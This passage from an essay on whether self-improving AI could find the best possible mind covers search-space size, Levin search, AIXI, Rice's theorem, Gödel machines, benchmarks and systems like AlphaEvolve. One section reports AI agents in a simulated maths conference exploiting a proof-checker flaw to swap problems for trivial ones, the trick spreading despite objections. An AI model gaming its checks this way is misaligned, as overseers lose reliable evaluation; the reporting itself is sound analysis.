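Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program and proves that there are infinitely many minds. He accepts that a single different fact is enough to make a different mind, and points out that identical twins have different minds because they have had different experiences. If a mind's favourite number is N, copying it and changing the number to N + 1 makes a new mind. There is always a larger number, so this can be repeated forever. A similar proof works for designs. An engineer can add a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a program, or two, or three, and each version is a different design.

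The set of minds is infinite but countable, so a numbered list could include them all. Yampolskiy's procedure would produce such a list by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode minds. Rice's theorem (a result about what one program can find out about another) rules out a perfect test for which numbers to keep, so he puts a time limit on each check. Every mind that passes its check turns up after a finite number of steps, but the list has no end, and at any moment the procedure has found only a finite part of it.

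That doesn't by itself refute the strong reading, because many of the minds on the list don't differ in ways that matter. Two minds that differ only in their favourite number would do almost any job equally well, and a program that waits two nanoseconds after each step is a slower copy of one that doesn't wait. Anyone who understood what the delay does could reject the whole infinite family of slow versions. The strong reading allows this, because it lets the machine rule designs out without trying them. So Yampolskiy's proofs are sound but weak evidence against the strong reading.

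The proofs also need unlimited storage. A longer favourite number takes up more memory, and at some point the mind would need more matter than exists. Yampolskiy similarly says that there is no largest mind in principle, but that in practice physics would limit a mind's size because it has to run on something.

A finite amount of matter allows only a finite number of designs, but that number is enormous. A memory of n bits can hold 2^n different contents, which is 1,024 for ten bits and about a million for twenty. A one-kilogram machine that stored one bit in each atomic nucleus would have about 10^25 bits, so it could hold 2^(10^25) different designs. Written out, that number has about 3 × 10^24 digits, while the number of operations available, 10^120, has only 121 digits.

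### One bit for each doubling

Nearly all of those designs are strings of random bits that do nothing useful. The difficulty is finding the useful ones. The simplest method is exhaustive search, which means trying every design one after another.

There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Suppose a computer can just get through all the 100-bit strings in a year. To get through all the 101-bit strings in a year, it has to be twice as fast. Each doubling of computing therefore adds one bit to the length that a machine can search completely. (Shorter strings hardly change this, since all of them together number one less than the strings of length n.)

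Moore's law thus adds one bit every two years to the length of the designs that an exhaustive search can cover. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, which adds about 3.3 bits a year, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If the doublings speed up, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario, the bits arrive sooner, but each one still requires a full doubling of compute.

If testing a candidate took only one operation, the calculation would come out as follows.

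| Budget | Operations | Longest strings searched completely | The same length in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate for training the first AI to match top experts | 10^29 | 96 bits | 12 characters |
| The same budget after all the growth Forethought thinks possible | 10^61 | about 203 bits | 25 characters |
| Everything physics seems to allow | 10^120 | about 399 bits | 50 characters |

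The 10^32-fold growth between the first two rows adds 13 characters.

For comparison, Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up four trillion bits, ten billion times the length that 10^120 operations could cover. At 3.3 bits a year, an exhaustive search would take more than a trillion years to reach strings of that length, if computing could keep growing for that long.

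The comparison is a little unfair, because a much shorter program can produce a model's parameters by training on data. A bare-bones program for training a language model takes a few hundred lines, or roughly 80,000 bits, not counting the data or standard software. That is still about 200 times too long to find by trying every possible program.

Changing the assumptions makes little difference. Testing a design would take far more than one operation. If each test took 10^29 operations, as many as Forethought expects for training an expert-level AI, the budget would cover 10^91 candidates, or about 302 bits. If physicists have underestimated the total number of operations by a factor of a million, the true limit is only 20 bits, or a few characters, higher.

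### What a quantum computer could add

A quantum computer could search longer strings in the same number of steps. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that picks the one correct candidate out of N in about √N steps, while an ordinary search needs N/2 on average. With a trillion candidates, Grover's algorithm takes roughly 800,000 steps instead of 500 billion.

The algorithm starts with the computer in an equal combination of all N candidates. Each candidate has an "amplitude" of 1/√N, and the chance of reading out a particular candidate is the square of its amplitude, so the correct candidate starts with a chance of only 1/N. Each step applies the test to the whole combination at once and raises the correct candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N. After about 0.8 × √N steps, that amplitude is close to 1, and reading the result almost certainly gives the right answer.

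Since √(2^n) is 2^(n/2), Grover's algorithm doubles the number of bits that a given budget can cover. The 399 bits become about 800, or 100 characters of text. In 1997 Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better if it can only test candidates.

Even the doubling is a best case, because Grover's steps have to run one after another. Dividing the search among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster. The budget of 10^120 operations is spread over all the matter within reach, so the search would be divided about as much as it could be.

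### Levin's universal search

Exhaustive search spends as much effort on a string of random bits as on a string that a short rule could generate. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search in 1973 that favours short programs. It works on any problem where a machine can check a proposed answer, and it goes through programs in rounds:

1. In round k, run every program of up to k bits.
2. Give a program of length L a running time of 2^(k − L) steps, so that each extra bit of length halves its time.
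3. Check whatever the programs produce. If an answer is correct, stop.
4. Otherwise go on to round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, an 8-bit program gets four and a 10-bit program gets one. The time limits also keep the search from getting stuck on a program that runs forever, because the search moves on and comes back to it later. Levin's search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total for round k to at most 2^k steps.

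Suppose some program of length L finds and checks a correct answer in t steps. It gets enough time as soon as 2^(k − L) reaches t, so the whole search costs at most about

4 × 2^L × t steps

The length of the answer affects this formula only through the time it takes to write the answer down. If a 30-bit program prints a million-bit answer in a million steps, Levin's search would find that answer in about 10^15 steps, leaving out the factor of 4. Today's AI chips could do that in roughly a second, whereas trying every million-bit answer would be hopeless. If the shortest such program had 60 bits instead, the search would take about 36 years on the same hardware.

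The search therefore depends on whether good designs have a short description length, the number of bits needed to write a design as a program. Yampolskiy contrasts 10^13, which takes only a few symbols to write, with a string of 10,000 random digits, which has no shorter description. No general method can calculate the shortest description of a string, so nobody knows how short the descriptions of the best designs are.

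If a program needs 10^29 steps to turn into an expert-level AI, Levin's search could find it with a budget of 10^120 steps only if the program were no longer than about 300 bits. Nobody has proved that such a short program is impossible, but nothing people have built comes close. Finding it would support only the weak reading, because longer designs would remain untried.

A suitable programming language can make a good design much shorter. Modern AI programs are only a few hundred lines long partly because one line can call a large body of existing code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a variant of Levin's search, does something similar by letting new programs reuse the solutions to earlier problems. This can save an enormous amount of searching, but only for designs that resemble the code already available, so a language that made every good design short would need to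 have most of the solutions built in.

In his paper on self-improving software, Yampolskiy describes how an AI could apply Levin's search to itself, considering every possible piece of source code up to some length and adopting one that it could prove to be an improvement. He calls this theoretically optimal but not feasible in practice. Schmidhuber was more hopeful, and argued that his "Gödel machines", programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove the change will help, were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied in 2012 that their implementation lagged far behind the theory.

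### Designs that behave alike

Counting strings overstates the number of designs worth trying, because many programs do the same thing. For instance, swapping two neurons in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10^2567 equivalent orders, and a search that accounted for this could skip all but one.

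That factor is far larger than 10^120, but it removes only about 8,530 bits from the description. If each of the 1,000 neurons has 1,000 incoming connections, and each connection takes four bits, the layer takes four million bits, so the saving is about 0.2%. Exhaustive search could cover designs of this size only if all but about one bit in 10,000 were redundant.

There are too many designs to try even if we ignore how they work and count only what they do. A test with 400 yes-or-no questions has 2^400 possible sets of answers, which is more than 10^120, and for each set there is a simple program that gives exactly those answers. Any serious measure of intelligence would need more than 400 questions.

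### Ruling out whole regions

A stronger reply is that a clever machine wouldn't need to try most designs, because it could reason about many of them at once. A combination lock with ten dials has ten billion settings. If it clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, a thief can open it in at most 100 tries, because each click lets the thief reject a billion or more settings at once.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of saving most closely in a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that exhaustive search settles the question in 2^n steps. But if A is false, B is true and C is false, the example condition fails whatever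 the other variables are. With 100 variables, a search can therefore skip the 2^97 assignments that contain those three values.

An algorithm from 1985 uses this to solve 3-SAT in about 1.618^n steps instead of 2^n. For 100 variables, that is 8 × 10^20 steps instead of 10^30. With this algorithm, each doubling of computing power lets a computer handle about 1.4 more variables in the same time. By 2018, better algorithms had raised this to about 2.6.

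Many researchers thought such gains had a limit. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. If it were true, each doubling of computing power would let an algorithm handle at most 1/c more variables.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, for which the exponent grows more slowly than n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the details on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the running time is

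2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. Because √(log n) eventually grows faster than log log n, each doubling of computing buys more variables as the problems get larger, without any limit. The algorithm can even count how many assignments meet all the conditions.

A model at Anthropic independently found a similar algorithm. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). Both companies also published proofs that a computer can check.

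So an algorithm that uses the structure in a problem can break a barrier that experts had expected to hold for more than 25 years. This is a reason to be cautious about saying that a search through designs must take exponential time. The hypothesis rested largely on the fact that many people had failed to find a better algorithm, and claims that nobody could ever rule out designs in bulk often rest on the same kind of evidence.

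The new algorithm brings no practical gain, though, because it would only do exhaustive search on any problem that a computer could ever hold. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the faster of the algorithm's two versions does nothing else unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). By Lloyd's estimate, all the matter within reach could store about 10^90 bits, or 2^299.

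In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. When such a program reaches a contradiction, it finds the few choices that caused it and adds a condition forbidding that combination, so it can skip every other assignment that contains it. These programs often solve problems with huge numbers of variables quickly, although some problems are still too hard for them.

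The refutation also doesn't affect the one-bit-per-doubling calculation. An algorithm for 3-SAT can analyze the conditions before it tries any assignment. In an unstructured search, the machine can only submit a candidate and learn whether it passes, so each failure rules out only that candidate. The figure of about 2^n tests comes from counting the candidates, not from a conjecture that a new algorithm could overturn. Bennett's limit on quantum search is also a proved theorem.

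The search for intelligent designs falls between these cases. A machine can read a design's program and can often reject a whole family of designs for one reason, as with the added delays. For the strong reading to hold, such reasons would have to eliminate all but 10^120 of the 2^(10^25) designs that a kilogram of matter could hold, and no known argument about minds rules out nearly that many.

### McDermott's complexity objection

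A better algorithm for problems like 3-SAT could still change this picture. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed answer that quickly. 3-SAT is "NP-complete", so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most experts think the two classes are different, but no one has proved it.

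Deciding whether any design of under a million bits passes this quick test is a problem in NP. If P equalled NP, and the algorithm were fast enough to use, a machine could find such a design without trying every one. The October refutation doesn't achieve this, because its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence relies on an extendible (easily improved) method of building AI. In *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), Drew McDermott claims that no such method exists unless P equals NP. He also made this objection in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012).

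For his proof, McDermott defined an extendible method as one in which each round of improvement produces a program that can solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems up to a certain size from an NP-complete class. The size grows with every round. If such a method existed, anyone could solve a large 3-SAT problem by running the method for enough rounds and using the resulting program. Problems of every size would then have a fast solution, so P would equal NP.

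Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered McDermott in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP, but thought he had defined an intelligence explosion wrongly. In their view, it requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The program doesn't have to solve every problem in an NP-complete class, which humans can't do either. Muehlhauser later said that he had sent McDermott this reply and that McDermott agreed with it.

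The reply seems right, and recent experience supports it. Finding a proof of a theorem is a typical NP problem. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers. Less than five years later, AI models were finding new proofs, though no one had settled whether P equals NP. He now says that few real-world problems other than breaking codes would still need P to equal NP.

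Another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, argued that a machine can't create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers gave a related reply, that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so we can't infer much about how intelligent a system can be from its class.

McDermott's theorem is a more serious objection to the strong reading. If P doesn't equal NP, self-improvement will never produce a general shortcut through every search whose results are easy to check. On the same assumption, Yampolskiy expects that some classes of problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better ones will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

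The size of the space can also support the weak reading. Chalmers argues that because "computational space is vast", it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. Size alone doesn't prove that better minds exist, since almost all the programs in a huge space could be useless. But evolution produced the human brain after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities, using living cells and selecting for survival rather than intelligence. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that small sample included the best possible mind.

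## Whether a machine can tell that one design is better than another

If minds better than the human one are possible, a machine searching for them has to be able to recognise one. Programs that do a single job are easy to compare. One sorting program is better than another if it produces the same lists in less time or with less memory. Yampolskiy points out that general-purpose systems are harder to compare, because a change that improves one ability may damage another. If a rewrite makes an AI better at physics and worse at languages, someone must decide how much each ability matters before the rewrite can count as an improvement. Havel had the same difficulty with his intelligence space, where distances can be used to compare only minds with similar profiles.

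### Reward in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for all agents in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their framework an agent takes actions, and an environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. An environment is any program that can give such answers, so it could be a board game, a maze or a simulated laboratory. The agent's score is

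Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, scaled between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

The weights can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a guessing game whose program takes 2 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) The game then has a weight of 1/4. The maze has a weight of 1/32 if its program takes 5 bits, and 1/8 if it takes 3.

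| | Reward in the game | Reward in the maze | Score if the maze takes 5 bits | Score if the maze takes 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.203 | 0.288 |

Both agents are the same in the last two columns, but A wins in one and B in the other. A wins whenever the maze's program is at least two bits longer than the game's.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects this justification. The objection has some force, because even if simplicity is a good guide to what is true, it may not be a good guide to what matters. An environment whose description is 100 bits longer than another's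 gets about 10^30 times less weight, and most environments where people would want to use an AI have long descriptions. Genewein and colleagues, in a report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, consider limiting the measure to tasks of present and future human interest. A strict limit would remove many of the theory's guarantees, and someone would have to choose the tasks.

Description length also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the length of that interpreter to any description. A 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30, and in the example above a difference of two bits reversed the ranking, so this fixed number of bits can matter even though theorists often treat it as negligible.

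In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. So the measure can rank designs only after someone has chosen a reference machine, and the theory doesn't specify which one to choose.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Once the language is fixed, one agent has the highest possible score by definition. Hutter calls it AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, and then repeats three steps:

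1. Discard the hypotheses that contradict what it has observed, and weight the rest by simplicity. If a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program both fit everything so far, AIXI gives the 10-bit one four times the weight.
2. Work out, for each possible action, the total future reward to expect, averaged over the remaining hypotheses and assuming the best choices later on.
3. Take the action with the highest expected reward, and observe what happens.

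Some hypotheses only give probabilities for each observation, and AIXI lowers the weight of those that predicted badly. AIXI doesn't need a separate instruction to explore, because if opening a door would probably reveal something useful, opening it already has a high expected reward. AIXI won't do best in every environment, since one may punish the same first move that another rewards, but no agent has a higher weighted average reward across environments.

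No computer can run AIXI. To weigh the hypotheses, it would have to know what every possible program does, including programs that run forever without producing an answer, and no procedure can sort those out in general. Hutter therefore described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each at most *t* steps per decision. It takes about

t × 2^l steps for every action

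With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps each, one action takes about 10^36 operations, ten million times Forethought's estimate for training the first expert-level AI. With 400-bit programs, one action would take more than the 10^120 operations that seem physically possible. Each extra bit doubles the number of operations, just as in exhaustive search. More practical approximations can learn simple games, but Genewein and colleagues say that theory of this kind has not been the main source of progress in AI.

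AIXI also could not consider a change to its own design. Its hypotheses include only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so it can't represent itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this.

### Whether the search has an endpoint

Nobody can build AIXI, so a self-improving machine could not reach it as a final design. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a limit that ever more powerful systems can approach from below. A finite amount of matter allows only finitely many designs, so at least one must have the highest score, but a machine that built such a design would have no general way of finding out that no other scored higher.

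In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter, like Chalmers, separates an explosion of speed from one of intelligence. He imagines digital minds that live in a simulated world and keep improving it. If the whole simulation speeds up, its inhabitants may notice only that the physical world outside seems to slow down. Their score on the Legg-Hutter measure stays the same, because it counts rewards per step of interaction and both agent and environment have sped up. Speed does raise the score when the agent speeds up but its environment doesn't. A chess program with a minute per move plays better on a faster chip, because it can look further ahead. By this measure, the ever-faster doublings of computing speed in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay increase intelligence only to the extent that extra thinking time leads to better decisions.

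Hutter also considers whether intelligence is bounded. On this measure it is, because the weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. An agent that scores 0.6 can't double its score even once, so scores can't keep doubling as in Moore's law. But we can infer little from this limit about how far machines could surpass people, because nobody can calculate where humans fall on the scale, and a small rise in the score could include the ability to solve a great many problems that people can't solve today.

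### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

A simpler test than the full measure would be whether a new design does its job at least as well as the old one. No general method can answer even that question.

The reason comes from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, loops forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

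Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. He showed that no single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Suppose we take a good design and make it run some program X to the end before doing anything else. The new design eventually does everything the old one did if X stops, and otherwise does nothing. A procedure that could always tell whether one design is better than another could therefore solve the halting problem.

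These theorems rule out a single procedure that judges every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Xavier Leroy and colleagues, for instance, proved that their compiler CompCert preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. A machine can also restrict its search to designs written in a way that makes them easy to check. It will miss some good designs this way, but that hardly matters for the weak reading.

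Time limits help even more. A machine can find out whether a design answers within a million steps just by running it for that long. Any useful design must act within some deadline, so testing with a deadline excludes little of value.

In principle, limited memory also removes the obstacle. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But for a machine with just 400 bits, that check could take more than 10^120 steps. Since physical designs are finite, Rice's theorem doesn't refute the strong reading. It does mean that a machine can't count on a shortcut that settles every case, and without one it has to run the designs.

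### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A self-improver that accepted only proven improvements would never make itself worse by mistake, provided its assumptions were true. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, is based on this idea. It runs its ordinary program alongside a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, environment, code and goal, which is to maximize its expected future reward. The searcher uses a method related to Levin's search to look for a proof that making a certain change to the code now leads to more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself in this way, including the searcher.

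A Gödel machine rewrites itself only if it can prove that making the change now is better than continuing to search, since the search might find a better rewrite later. Yampolskiy worries that a system that never accepts a temporary loss could get stuck on a design when all similar designs are worse. A Gödel machine can accept a temporary loss, but only if it can prove that later gains will outweigh it.

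That condition is very hard to meet. A board game has exact rules from which a machine can derive theorems, but nobody has a complete set of axioms for a chip factory, a market or the text on the internet. Researchers can't prove from first principles that a new training method will produce a better language model, so they train one and test it. If the axioms are wrong about the world, a valid proof can also lead the machine to accept a harmful change.

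A machine that relies on proofs to compare designs could miss real improvements. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent and usable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He also proved that no such set can prove its own consistency. The machine therefore can't prove in general that everything provable from its own axioms is true, which makes it hard to justify handing over to a successor that will act on its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this obstacle in 2013 and found only partial ways around it.

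AI systems have become far better at finding proofs, which reduces the computation needed to search for them, but they still have to prove the right thing. The October algorithm for 3-SAT, for instance, has a computer-checked proof but brings no practical gain. A Gödel machine would have to prove that a change increases its actual reward, not just that it improves the formula for running time.

Even where the goal is clear, gains may run out quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs without changing what they do. If someone ran it on its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second. After a few more rounds, it would find nothing left to improve.

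### How much an isolated machine can learn

Yampolskiy also asks whether a machine could improve itself while cut off from the world. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, had derived a limit for this case in *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs* (2010). Suppose program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no input from outside and no random choices. Anyone can then reproduce the nth program from P₁, a short instruction to keep running each program's output, and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so

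description length of Pₙ ≤ description length of P₁ + about log₂ n + a constant

Under Mahoney's bound, an isolated machine gains at most about 20 bits of information beyond the constant after a million generations, and at most about 399 after 10^120 generations. This counts heavily against the strong reading for such a machine. Almost all of the 2^(10^25) designs that a kilogram of matter could hold have no description much shorter than themselves, so the machine could never produce them as successors.

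Mahoney's bound is much less evidence against the weak reading, because information in this sense isn't the same as ability. For example, apart from the random numbers used in training, AlphaZero's shortest description is hardly longer than its training program and the rules of chess, yet self-play took it from beginner to stronger than any human. The extra ability came from computation, which the bound doesn't limit.

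Self-play works for chess because the rules determine who has won. An isolated machine can't work out this way whether a drug is safe or how a new material behaves. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. A machine with an internet connection escapes Mahoney's bound, since a single gigabyte is 8 billion bits. Escaping the bound doesn't mean those bits are useful, because a stream of coin flips would escape it too.

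### The evaluation problem

AI developers mostly judge designs by testing them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the theory into a practical test. They generated random programs in a small language, used them as environments, and averaged each agent's rewards. *SuperARC*, a newer benchmark that Genewein and colleagues mention, also generates tasks of different description lengths, so its makers can keep producing harder ones. Developers can always generate more tasks for tests like these, but each test covers only a sample of the possible tasks, and the choice of language still affects the result.

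Genewein and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation problem", which they consider one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Developers need tests that give frequent feedback, measure general ability and still work when the system is better than any person. Nobody knows how to build a finite benchmark that does this. AI systems are reaching the top scores on existing benchmarks faster and faster, and once they pass human level, there are no human solutions to compare their answers with.

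A stronger search also makes a flawed test less reliable. Suppose one design in a million gets a perfect score by exploiting a bug. Someone who compares ten designs will almost certainly not encounter one of these, but a machine that tries ten million will find about ten and rank them at the top.

Genewein and colleagues report that a group of AI agents found such a bug during a simulated mathematics conference, where they had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a flaw in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. Proof is therefore a safe test only if the proof-checking software is sound, and a self-improving system would have a strong incentive to look for flaws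 in it.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could create new tests automatically, for example by having systems compete or set each other problems. Competition needs no human judge, but it doesn't always rank systems clearly, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Alternatively, they suggest that developers could use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are harder to exhaust. But feedback on those goals is infrequent, and each round of improvement would have to wait for it.

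### Judging research before anyone has done it

Testing every idea takes a lot of resources, so human researchers rely on judgment to choose which ones to try. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models have this judgment with *TASTE*, a benchmark of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher scored alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. Baig, Joren and Benton used these scores to build 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

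Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The models agreed with them 41% to 60% of the time, and guessing would average 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be useful if its errors were random, because the majority of 101 independent judgments would be right about 98% of the time. But some of the errors that Baig and colleagues found were systematic, and asking a model the same question repeatedly won't average those out. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, and they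 did 17 points better on 18 of the pairs when the question was removed.

The comparison with humans is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Readers of the online summary of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. One of the study's authors conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposed research, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts and can't show whether the experts were right.

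Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. If a self-improving AI judged designs no better than today's models did here, it would have to build and test designs to find out which were good. Its progress would then depend on how many designs it could test and on whether the tests measured what its developers wanted.

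## How guided search finds better designs, and what it misses

A machine that has to build and test its designs can still make progress without testing many of them. In a guided search, it repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to a design that already works.
2. Test the changed design.
3. Keep it if it does well enough.
4. Use the record of earlier tests to choose the next change.

The last step separates guided search from exhaustive search, where a failed test doesn't affect which candidate comes next. Measuring how much the record helps, and what the search misses, requires a space small enough that someone has tried every design in it.

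### A space small enough to map

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) mapped one such space completely. The space contains neural networks that sort small photographs into categories. Each network repeats a single building block, called a cell, and only the cell varies. A cell has at most seven nodes and nine connections, and each node between the input and the output performs one of three operations. There are about 510 million ways to specify a cell, but most are invalid or compute the same thing as another, which leaves about 423,000 different networks.

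Ying and colleagues trained every network three times at each of four training lengths. These more than five million training runs would have taken over 100 years on a single TPU, Google's AI chip.

Most of the networks labelled more than 90% of the photographs correctly. The best reached 94.32%, while cells modelled on two famous human designs reached 93.12% and 92.95%. Eleven other networks scored too close to the best to tell them apart. Picking at random would find one of these twelve about once in 50,000 tries.

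The map also shows why guided search can work. Networks a few changes apart tend to have similar accuracy, where one change means adding or removing a connection or swapping an operation. The similarity fades at about six changes. Since 35% of the space lies within six changes of a top network, a search often starts close enough to one for earlier results to guide it.

Ying and colleagues then ran several search methods 500 times each, looking up the results instead of training the networks again. The three best methods overtook random search after about 25 networks. They matched its final result in a fifth of the time, which was enough to train roughly 1,000 networks, or one in 400 of the whole space. But another method that tried to learn from earlier results did no better than random search.

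We know that 94.32% is the best score in the space only because every network in it was evaluated. A guided search might find that network on its thirtieth try, but it couldn't establish that nothing better remained. This hardly matters for the weak reading, because a machine can recognise an improvement by comparing a new design with the old one, but it matters for the strong reading, because a design the search skipped could still be better.

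The space was also tiny. A 19-bit number, little more than two characters of text, is enough to label every network in it. Each extra bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search, so searching a space whose labels are 30 bits longer, about six characters in total, would take around 100 billion TPU-years.

The search space was also unusually favorable. Ying and colleagues chose its limits so that it would include cells like the two famous ones, and most of its networks worked well, whereas almost all random programs do nothing useful. The same limits excluded more complex designs, which is partly why even the best network fell short of the records of the time.

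### Systems that improve parts of AI

AI developers work in larger spaces that nobody can map, so they measure success by improvement over earlier designs. Two systems presented in 2025 use large language models to propose the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs to solve other people's problems, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own program. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents that look for ways to train other models to behave better.

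| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Blocks of code that a user had marked | The rest of the code, the language models and the scoring program | The user's scoring program | 23% faster code for a key calculation, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which version to modify | Two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |
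| Automated alignment researchers | The training method and data for a small model | The small model, the training time, the tests and the AI researchers themselves | Three to five safety benchmarks for each problem, plus a hidden one | Gains on all ten problems, and better results than the best human idea on all seven that people attempted |

In each round, AlphaEvolve draws an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration. A language model suggests an edit, and the system runs the edited program and stores it with its score. The results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of one from the database.

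AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best comparable method had needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's edits, so the 1% saving in their training time is a case of self-improvement, but a very small one compared with the overall trend in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they gain 1% about every three days.

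AlphaEvolve can work only on problems that a computer can score, which excludes any that need manual experiments. It also needs a starting program, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to supply code that already works correctly and needs only optimising.

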